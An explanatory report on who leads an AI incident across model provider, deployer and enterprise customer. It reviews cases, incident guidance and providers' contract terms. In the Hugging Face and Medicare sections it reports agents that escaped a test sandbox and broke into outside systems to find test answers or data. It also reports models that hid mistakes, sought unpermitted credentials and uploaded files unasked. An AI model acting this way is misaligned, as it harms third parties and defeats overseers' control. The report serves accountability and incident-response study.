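# Who leads when an AI incident involves a model provider, an application deployer and an enterprise customer

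## The three companies and what each can see and do

Many AI products reach their users through three companies. One trains a general-purpose AI model, a second builds a product on it, and a third buys the product and provides it to staff, patients or shoppers. When the product causes harm, each company holds part of the evidence and part of the means to stop the harm. Deciding who should lead the response therefore starts with what each company can see and do.

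### The parties

The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others, usually through an online interface (an API) that receives requests from other companies' software. The application deployer builds a product on that model and sells or offers it. Its engineers write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with each request. They also connect the databases and tools the product needs and add filters on what goes in and comes out. The enterprise customer is the organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a chain of shops, that buys the application and uses it with its staff or the public. The end user is the person who types a question and reads the answer.

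A deployer may get a model through a cloud host instead of directly from the provider. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from several providers to companies that already keep their systems on Amazon's computers. After a provider delivers a model, Amazon copies the provider's software into accounts that Amazon staff own and run, and that the provider cannot enter. A deployer that uses Bedrock therefore has a fourth company, Amazon, to call when something goes wrong.

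One company can fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on them, so it is both the model provider and the application deployer for that product.

EU law uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from everyday speech. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The software company that builds an application is thus a "provider" (more exactly a "downstream provider", since it integrates a model into a system), and its enterprise customer is the "deployer", so two companies can read the same clause about "the deployer" and each conclude that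 the duty falls on the other.

### Incident response, command and coordination

An incident is an event in which an AI product's output or action causes harm, or comes close enough to need an urgent response. Incident response is the organised work of noticing the event, limiting the harm, finding the cause and restoring normal service. The US standards agency NIST publishes a widely used guide to this work for cybersecurity, Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions. In Govern, Identify and Protect, an organisation prepares by setting policy and assigning authority, learning what systems and risks it has, and putting safeguards in place. In Detect, Respond and Recover, staff find and analyse a possible incident, act on it,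 and restore what it damaged. Responding includes containment, which means stopping or limiting the harm before anyone fully knows its cause. The 2012 edition, written when most incidents were over in a day or two, left lessons to a review at the end. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the current edition has staff pass on lessons as they learn them.

The guide fits AI incidents only in part. It covers cybersecurity events, and an assistant that gives bad medical advice with no attacker involved is not obviously one. It is also written for a single organisation that draws on suppliers for help. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this organisation consider naming a lead for each incident. They also want its contracts to define what a supplier may do on its behalf, including whether the supplier may immediately shut off a service to contain damage. This works when one organisation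 is plainly in charge and the rest are contractors, but the guide offers much less for three companies that each run part of the same product.

Command is the authority to set the aims of a response and direct the people carrying it out, while coordination is sharing information and aligning actions without the authority to give orders. Nelson and colleagues use "incident coordination" in much this sense, to mean telling the other parties what one is doing and plans to do next. If a model provider tells a deployer that it will restore the old model at three o'clock, the two are coordinating. If the deployer can require the provider to restore it by three, the deployer has command, at least over that decision.

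The technical ability to act in an incident does not give a company authority over the others. A provider can withdraw a model from every deployer within minutes and still have no say over whether a hospital calls its patients. A senior manager could settle such matters by giving an order if everyone worked for the same company, but nobody can do this across independent companies unless a contract or law has already given them the authority.

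### What each party can see and change

The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that control over an AI system shifts along the chain. Upstream developers have privileged knowledge of the model, while the context in which others deploy it shapes its actual effects. NTIA wanted information about intended uses to pass down the chain and reports of actual effects to pass back up. The table shows what each company can usually see and do when the model runs on the provider's or a host's servers. Contracts and technical settings can change any of these arrangements.

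| Party | Can normally see | Can normally change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Changes to the model and its servers; patterns of faults and complaints across many deployers | The model version; built-in safeguards; a deployer's access to the model | The deployer's databases and tools; who was harmed |
| Cloud host, if there is one | Traffic and faults on its own platform | Routing and capacity; when a provider's fix reaches its platform | How the model was trained; what happened after an answer left the platform |
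| Application deployer | Its instructions, filters and tool settings; application logs; complaints from all its customers | Those settings; the application version; which model the application uses; whether the application runs at all | What changed inside the model; other deployers' experience |
| Enterprise customer | Who used the product, for what, and what happened to them | Whether its staff or the public can use the product; what replaces it; contact with the people harmed | Whether the fault lies in the model or the application; whether other customers have it |
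| End user | The answer and its consequences | Whether to rely on the answer; whether to report it | Nearly everything behind the screen |

The provider's main advantage is that it can see and act across all its customers. It may notice trouble before any of them does because it can compare events across all of them, as Nelson and colleagues point out about cyberattacks. It can also often end a fault for everybody with a rollback, a return to an earlier version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, illustrates both abilities and their limits. On August 5 of that year, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. The error initially affected about 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August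 31. Two other bugs, from changes that Anthropic deployed in late August, corrupted some outputs, and engineers rolled those changes back.

During those weeks, a deployer monitoring its own application would have seen some bad answers among many good ones, with little way to find out why. Anthropic itself took weeks to identify the causes. Its tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. User reports helped it isolate the problems. A provider's broad view is therefore less useful than it sounds unless deployers and their customers send it examples of what went wrong.

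In the same case, two deployers of the same model could have had incidents of different severity, with different end dates, depending on their host. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The output corruption did not affect customers on either host. Anthropic began deploying its routing fix on September 4 and had completed it on its own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16, but the fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock when the company published its account.

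The deployer controls the layer that turns a model into a product, and a fault there can look much like a fault in the model. Anthropic is both the model provider and the deployer for Claude Code, its programming assistant. On April 16, 2026, it added an instruction to the Claude Code system prompt telling the model to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. The problem affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at once, as one would expect of a fault in the layer above the models. InfoQ (2026) reported that the API and the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) were unaffected. Rolling back a model would not have helped. If a separate company had made Claude Code, Anthropic could have checked its own servers for days without finding a fault.

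The deployer also normally has the fullest technical record of an incident, since its logs can show the user's question, the documents the application retrieved, the instructions in force and the model's reply. How complete that record is depends on choices the deployer made before the incident. On Bedrock, for example, a company must turn on the AWS feature that records model inputs and outputs. According to AWS's *Data retention* guide, the account holder decides whether Amazon keeps them at all.

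The enterprise customer sees the least of the system's technical workings but knows the most about the harm. It can identify who received a wrong answer, check its own records to see whether that person acted on it, and phone them. It can also withdraw the product from its users before anyone has explained the fault. People who are harmed are likely to contact this company first, because it is the one they know. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, cites a Canadian airline whose chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares. The airline had to pay the passenger $812.02.

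A customer that switches off the product protects only its own users. The deployer can suspend the application for all its customers, and the provider can withdraw a model from every application that uses it. A wider action stops more harm if the diagnosis is right, but does more damage if it is wrong. For example, rolling back a model may fix one product but break another that its developers have already adapted to the new version.

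*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. This is a sensible starting rule, and it assigns much of the work in an incident. The provider examines the model, the deployer examines the application, and the customer finds the people affected. The rule does not settle who decides when those tasks conflict, for instance when the deployer wants to keep a faulty version running briefly to study it and the customer wants it off.

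### When the deployer runs the model itself

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own or rented machines. A deployer that does this takes over much of what the provider controls when it hosts the model. The deployer decides whether and when to install a new version, so an update cannot arrive unannounced. It can also roll back to an earlier version without the provider's permission and record every request. In CoSAI's description of this arrangement, the company running the model is also responsible for serving it, for guardrails and for monitoring, while any cloud company involved supplies only computing, storage and networking.

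In exchange, the deployer loses some of the developer's help. The developer of an open-weight model does not see the traffic of companies that run their own copies, so it can warn one company about a fault at another only if someone reports the fault. It also cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. It still knows how it trained the model and can publish a corrected version, but the deployer has to install it. The deployer and the customer therefore have to contain the incident themselves, with the developer as an adviser if they can reach it.

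If the deployer also retrains or otherwise alters the model, a fault may come from the original or from the alteration, and the developer may be unable to reproduce it. Under EU law, only some modifications make the deployer the provider of the altered model, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS on the European Commission's July 2025 guidance. One company can therefore have practical control over a model while another is legally responsible for it.

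### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

A pharmacy chain, the enterprise customer, buys an assistant that answers patients' messages about their medicines. The seller is a software company, the application deployer, which built the assistant on a model provider's hosted model. After an update to the model, the assistant starts telling some patients the wrong dose.

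## Who took charge in recent AI incidents

A patient who got the wrong dose would probably complain to the pharmacy chain. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a similar dispute, between a customer and the company they had dealt with directly. Several organisations had to act at once in larger incidents since then, and dated records show who told whom in some of them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could buy a ticket first and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. This contradicted the airline's policy, and Moffatt discovered the error when Air Canada refused his claim. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it, but Air Canada still would not pay.

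In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt.

The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, does not bind other courts, and settled only who owed the passenger money. The tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked and did not have to consider whether a supplier shared the blame. Still, under its reasoning, an enterprise customer can owe compensation for a fault that only its suppliers can find. This liability gives the customer a strong interest in how the incident is handled, but no power to direct the response.

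### FoloToy's teddy bear

In the FoloToy case, OpenAI was the model provider and FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, was the application deployer. FoloToy sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. On November 13, 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, reported that the bear had talked to its researchers about sexual matters. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the bear had also explained how to find and light matches.

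Both companies acted within about a week of the report. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its usage policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and all its other products and began auditing their safety. Notebookcheck's *ChuckyGPT* (2025) quotes the statements each company sent to PIRG.

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy's access quickly because it did not first need to establish whether the fault lay in GPT-4o, in FoloToy's instructions to the model or in missing filters. But the suspension covered only OpenAI's own models, and Gizmodo reported that Kumma drew on models from several companies. FoloToy's halt to sales protected only future buyers, not families who already owned a bear. Only FoloToy could change how the toy behaved on every model, or write to the owners it could identify.

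Press accounts leave open whether FoloToy did either of those things, whether the two companies spoke before they acted, and whether anyone warned the other model providers. They do establish that an outside group found the problem and that the provider and the deployer each then used the power it had. FoloToy sold to the public, so no enterprise customer took part.

### The theft of data through Drift

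More parties had to act in August 2025, when attackers stole data through Drift, an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft sells to businesses. These businesses connect Drift to the systems where they keep customer records or email, such as Salesforce and Google Workspace. The connections depend on tokens, digital keys that let one application enter another without a password. The attackers took tokens from Drift and used them to copy the businesses' data. According to the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the attack affected more than 700 organisations.

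The structure of the Drift case is close to that of the pharmacy case. Salesloft was the application deployer, and the businesses that bought Drift were the enterprise customers. Salesforce and Google were in a position similar to a model provider's, since each could cut Drift off from its own platform for everyone but could not see what had happened inside Drift. The case doesn't show how to diagnose a fault in an AI model, because no such fault was involved.

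*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), a notice from Google's security researchers, dates the theft from Salesforce accounts to August 8–18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. According to UpGuard, Salesforce notified the analytics company Heap on August 22 and the software company JFrog on August 23, so both heard from the platform rather than the company whose product the attackers had used. Google and Salesloft also notified organisations, and FINRA contacted the brokerage firms that used Salesloft or an affected supplier.

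Salesloft at first wrongly indicated that the theft had not affected customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce. On August 28 Larsen and colleagues added that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to enter a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the connection and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Companies that used Drift only for email had no reason to check their own systems for eight days after the first revocation.

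Each platform owner cut its own connection on its own schedule. According to Salesforce Ben, Salesforce announced on August 28 that it had disabled every link to Salesloft's technology, including products other than Drift. It later restored the links to Salesloft's other products but kept Drift disabled, according to TechTarget. Red Hot Cyber's *Salesloft Cyber Attack* (2025) dates Salesloft's shutdown of Drift to September 5, which was sixteen days after Salesloft had revoked the Salesforce tokens.

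It is unclear why Salesloft, the deployer, took so long to shut down Drift. It may not have known how far the attackers had got. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, traced the intrusion to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub, which the attackers had entered as early as March 2025. Salesloft presumably had the most business to lose from a shutdown, and the platform owners could disconnect Drift but could not make Salesloft turn it off.

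Google came closest to leading the response in public. It described the extent of the theft, later corrected that description and told all of Salesloft's customers what to do, although it did not use Drift and had no evident authority over Salesloft. Its influence seems to have come from having better evidence than anyone else had published.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's own agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) harmed outside organisations. Neither incident involved a deployer or enterprise customer between OpenAI and the organisations harmed, so they are evidence only on how soon a provider gives notice and how two organisations investigate together when neither can give the other orders.

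Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible or which model the agents used. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had removed the intruders, replaced the affected credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its forensic work before the two companies' teams connected.

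Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. They estimated that this would usually take days. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. This advice also applies to a deployer that expects to use its provider's model to investigate a fault.

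OpenAI discovered its part in the breach gradually. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted its security staff to unusual activity linked to the test, but nothing yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI gives this sequence in a technical report published in August 2026 and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

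Each company had part of the evidence, and they saw the connection only when they compared it. Containment also depended on both companies, since Hugging Face could close its own systems but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI ended the test runs soon after investigating the alert, and by July 23 it had reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down. It then found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29.

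OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, a day after finding the link. Hugging Face then published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's technical report followed four weeks later. The two companies investigated together, but each directed its own staff. This seems to have worked well enough, but it was not a hard test of a response without a leader. Hugging Face had already contained the break-in, so few urgent decisions remained that required one company to get the other's consent.

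OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their report. They concentrated on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, so their work is an independent check on the cause of the incident, but much less of a check on how the two companies handled it.

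### The Medicare portal breach

In the Australian case, the affected organisation had not noticed the breach before the provider wrote to it. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

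OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, which was 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It described the weakness in the portal, offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign of access to patient records. But it sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed it that day.

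Staff found the email in a routine check on the afternoon of September 11. They began testing whether the weakness was real after the weekend and confirmed it on September 15. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. In the meantime, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

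Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The released documents support this, but also show that the warning moved slowly inside the government. Hollingworth also reported that the breach might extend to three other government systems. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

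In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but its September notice to Services Australia took at least 29 days. Differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI knew who the victim was and whom to call. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had to pick one event out of an enormous archive and then find somebody to tell. But Services Australia depended more on being told, because it had no other way of learning that its portal was open to attack.

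A contract between a provider and a deployer can at least name an emergency contact. OpenAI and Services Australia seem to have had no such arrangement. Even with one, the same failure could occur between the deployer and its customer. If a provider promptly warns a deployer but the warning sits in the deployer's general support queue over a weekend, it is of little use to a hospital that relies on the deployer.

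### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On September 16, 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and announced a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. The earliest incident dated from October 2025.

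Under the new procedure, any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which will generally include those that involve third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them.

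These targets for informing the public are voluntary and separate from any legal deadline. Fried and Sabin mention no target for informing an organisation that the models have harmed, and the public timetable is loosest for those cases. When another company is involved, there is good reason to delay publication, because describing a weakness before its owner has fixed it may help attackers, but this is no reason to delay a private warning to the owner. A deployer therefore cannot use the six- and twelve-day figures to predict how soon its provider will contact it.

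### Who responds publicly when developer and deployer differ

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports about harm or near-harm involving AI. They downloaded it on March 10, 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed, then closely read the 48 incidents for which the archive's editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

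The database defines a response as an official public statement by an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the definition. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 fits the finding that 97% of the tagged reports fell short.) Many of the others described what victims, campaigners or legislators had done. Some included comments that a company gave when a journalist or regulator asked, and in these the companies often blamed somebody else. For example, after a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

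The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Because so few of the tagged reports came from the responsible companies, this difference does not show that split responsibility produces better responses. For large language models, Richards and colleagues found no response where another business had deployed a large technology company's model, but several where the technology company had deployed its own, such as Microsoft's statement about its chatbot Tay and Google's about historical images from Gemini. They suggest that the shift to deployment by third parties may have made the large companies less accountable.

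The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The database relies on English-language press coverage and on a few people who submit most of the reports, and a missing tag does not prove that a company stayed silent. It also defines "deployer" as whoever is responsible for the system in the real world, which could be the company that built an application or the one that bought it, so the study cannot show which of the two usually speaks.

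The FoloToy incident became public eight months after the download and only partly fits the pattern. Both the provider and the deployer responded within days, which is more than Richards and colleagues found in any comparable case. But they responded in emails to a campaign group or a journalist, which would count as indirect acknowledgements in the study.

Richards and colleagues found that some deployers responded substantially under pressure from the courts. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The Air Canada ruling also suggests that courts can put pressure on deployers, since claimants can sue the organisation they dealt with without knowing who supplied the software.

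### What the public record leaves out

No published account names one company as leading the whole response. There may have been no leader, or the companies may have agreed on one without saying so publicly. Outsiders have not seen the contract between OpenAI and FoloToy, or any record of calls between Salesloft, Salesforce and Google in the days around August 20. They know when Salesforce cut off Drift, but not whether Salesloft objected or who inside either company made the decision.

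The accounts also come largely from organisations that could be harmed by what they disclose. In its unusually detailed technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI admits to missed signals. It also says that outside lawyers were key partners in the response, and that CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. A company in that position has reason to be careful about how it describes its own delays.

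The public cases leave out incidents that companies resolved quietly. A provider may often warn a deployer about a faulty update, and the deployer may fix its product before any customer complains. Such successes would rarely appear in a newspaper or an incident database, so the public cases probably make joint responses look worse than they are. The public cases also leave out harm that nobody traced to an AI product, which makes joint responses look better than they are.

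Emails released to parliament added three facts to the record of the Medicare breach: the unread inbox, the lost weekend and the nine days it took for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office. Without them, the breach would have looked mainly like a case of a company waiting too long to give notice. The emails became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. A private deployer or its customers would normally face no such request.

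## What current contracts say about an incident

Most deployers keep their contracts private, but model providers publish their standard business terms. A deployer that signs up online accepts these terms unchanged, so they are the first place to check whether any company has authority over the others.

The software company that built the pharmacy assistant has one contract with the model provider and another with the pharmacy chain, but the chain and the provider have no contract with each other. In the provider's terms, "Customer" means the software company. The chain and its patients appear only as users of the software company's application, and the software company is responsible for what they do with it.

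### The published terms

OpenAI issued a Services Agreement in May 2025 and replaced it with a version that took effect on January 1, 2026. The older text may still bind some deployers, because an update does not normally apply to an order form that both companies signed before OpenAI announced the update. Much of the 2025 text seems to have survived in the new version. The clauses that ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes from the version online in August 2026 match the 2025 wording, including the exclusion of indirect damages and the right to leave after an update that removes functions. But ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) also records changes to five sentences on June 13, 2026. Only subscribers can see those changes, so a deployer should check the live text before relying on its exact wording.

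Two other documents add to the main agreement. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025), which took effect on the same day as the new agreement, covers personal data. The *Service terms* (OpenAI, 2026), updated on November 13, 2026, cover particular products and override the main agreement where the two conflict.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 17, 2025, and were still in place when ConductAtlas last captured them on October 21, 2026. They incorporate Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). The last column of the table covers the version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, approved that version on April 30, 2026.

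| Matter | OpenAI, standard terms | Anthropic, standard terms | OpenAI, US government terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | The law requires it; the customer broke the terms; a "Security Emergency" | A risk to the service or an attack on it; the customer or a user broke the rules; legal bars or sharply higher costs; a supplier cut Anthropic off | The law requires it; a "Security Emergency". Suspension for a breach of the terms goes through a disputes procedure |
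| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to warn first, unless urgent | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, not necessarily first | As in the standard terms |
| Notice of a personal data breach | "Without undue delay" | Within 48 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Model changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer may then leave | No notice duty in the main terms | No material reduction without the government's consent |
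| Responsibility for using outputs | Customer | Customer, who must also tell users to check facts | Customer |
| Provider covers the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer covers the provider for | Claims about its application, its inputs and outputs, or misuse | Claims about its inputs or misuse | Nothing |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions | Fees for the previous 12 months, except indemnities | As in the standard terms, but no cap for injury or death from negligence |
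| Confidential information | Only for affiliates, staff, contractors and agents who need it | Only for staff, agents and advisers who need it | As in the standard terms, subject to freedom of information law |
| Public statements | Neither side may discuss the relationship without written permission | Anthropic may name the customer unless it opts out | As in the standard terms |

### Suspending service over the provider's own mistake

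OpenAI cited a violation of its usage policies when it suspended the toymaker FoloToy. The pharmacy case is harder because a faulty model update caused the wrong doses and the software company broke no rule. To suspend the software company under clause 8.2 of the 2025 agreement, OpenAI would have to show that suspension was necessary to prevent or end a Security Emergency, unless a law required the suspension.

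The agreement defines that term by how the customer or its end users use the service. It covers any use that could plausibly threaten security, create a credible risk of harm, infringe someone's rights or lead to liability. On a broad reading, this includes the pharmacy case, because a patient who asks about a dose is using the service, and asking a faulty model could plainly lead to harm. The definition does not require the patient or the software company to have done anything wrong.

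The rest of clause 8.2 supports a narrower reading. OpenAI agrees to help restore access once it verifies that the customer (here, the deployer) "has resolved the condition requiring suspension". A deployer cannot resolve a fault inside OpenAI's model, which suggests that the drafters had problems on the deployer's side in mind. The broad reading is probably still better, because the definition depends on the consequences of use and not on blame. But a deployer that lost several days' business could reasonably contest it.

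OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 left less room for this argument. They allowed suspension to prevent a security risk "or other credible risk of harm or liability", whatever its cause. OpenAI added the reference to use later. The government version approved in April 2026 still has the same definition as the 2025 text.

Anthropic's clause has a different gap. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to any of its services from any source, including its own engineers. But an assistant that gives patients the wrong dose endangers the patients while the service itself runs normally. To use the clause, Anthropic would have to argue that a dangerous model is a risk to the service that depends on it. Neither provider's standard terms directly address the case where a provider discovers its own model is hurting people and wants to switch it off immediately.

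The doubt about suspension matters mainly when nobody knows which version is safe and the provider has to cut off access altogether. If a safe earlier version exists, OpenAI could presumably restore it as an update, since clause 2.3 lets it update its services periodically without the deployer's consent. A provider also seems unlikely to hesitate over a clause when patients are in real danger, because its contracts leave it liable for so little.

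A provider may use any of these powers but is not obliged to. If the software company finds the fault first, it can ask OpenAI to restore the old model but has no clear right to insist. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, but it does not promise that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. The software company's only certain power is to stop its own application from sending requests.

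### Who has to tell whom

A deployer would most want to hear about a model change before it causes trouble. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI must email the deployer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. That requirement suits the planned removal of a feature better than an accident. An update that makes a model better at most tasks but worse at doses may not count as a material reduction, and OpenAI cannot warn the deployer about a fault it has not found.

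The remedy is also too slow for an incident. The deployer has five business days after the notice to decide whether to end the agreement, and must then give 30 days' written notice. OpenAI deletes the customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days of termination unless the law requires it to keep them or the two companies have agreed otherwise in writing. A deployer that ends the agreement may therefore lose the provider's copy of the evidence. Anthropic also deletes data within 30 days of termination, but may keep what it needs to resolve a dispute with the customer or combat harmful use.

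The most detailed notice duties concern breaches of personal data. Anthropic must notify its customer within 48 hours of becoming aware of one, investigate it and cooperate with the customer's own investigation. Where reasonably possible, it must give the approximate number of people and records affected and describe the likely consequences. Its notice does not count as an admission of fault, so lawyers have one less reason to withhold it. In its standard addendum, OpenAI promises notice "without undue delay" but sets no limit in hours. It also promises reasonable assistance afterwards.

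A wrong dose would trigger none of these duties, because both addenda define a breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration, disclosure or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. In the pharmacy case, no attacker got in and no data leaked. The duties would have fitted the Drift theft better.

Even where the duties apply, delays can add up. If the software company also promised the pharmacy chain notice within 48 hours, both suppliers could meet their deadlines and the pharmacy chain could still learn of a breach four days after the provider did. Reporting deadlines set by law may be running in the meantime.

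Deployers' duties to report to model providers are even narrower. A deployer must promptly tell OpenAI about unauthorised access to its account or to the service, and must tell Anthropic if it believes its account has been compromised or is under an attack that may harm the service. Neither set of standard terms requires a deployer to report that a model has begun giving dangerous answers, although user reports of bad answers helped Anthropic isolate its faults in 2025.

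The rules on delivering notices could decide who is at fault after a missed warning. A notice from OpenAI to a deployer's account email address counts as given when OpenAI sends it, while Anthropic's notices take effect only when the other company receives them. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia reached an unattended inbox on a weekday. If a provider's warning reached the software company's unattended inbox on a Friday evening, OpenAI could say it had given notice, but Anthropic might not be able to. To give OpenAI formal notice, a deployer must email its legal department and send a copy to an office in San Francisco or Dublin. Engineers are free to telephone each other, but neither provider's standard terms set up an emergency line.

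### Who pays when an answer causes harm

Under clause 4.3, the customer is solely responsible for using outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable for its purpose. Anthropic also leaves the customer to decide whether outputs suit its use and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The pharmacy would therefore have to tell patients to check the dose elsewhere, which would make the assistant much less useful.

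OpenAI's service terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that the customer is responsible for complying with medical law. This provision is worded as a statement of purpose, so it is unclear whether a dosing assistant would breach it, but OpenAI could cite it to argue that the software company had accepted the risk. The terms also make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf. If the pharmacy's assistant could reorder medicines, the software company would be responsible to OpenAI for those orders.

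An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. Both providers offer deployers one for intellectual property claims, such as an author's allegation that an output copied a book. Neither offers one for physical harm to a deployer's users. The deployer must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the deployer's application or content, and "content" includes the model's outputs.

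Suppose the software company paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past 12 months, and the pharmacy chain recovers $2 million from the software company for harm to patients. Unless the software company could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, it could normally recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, because the cap is the previous 12 months' fees. If patients sued OpenAI directly, the software company would have to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. The indemnity clause has no exception for harm that OpenAI's own update caused, although a court might refuse to enforce it in that case.

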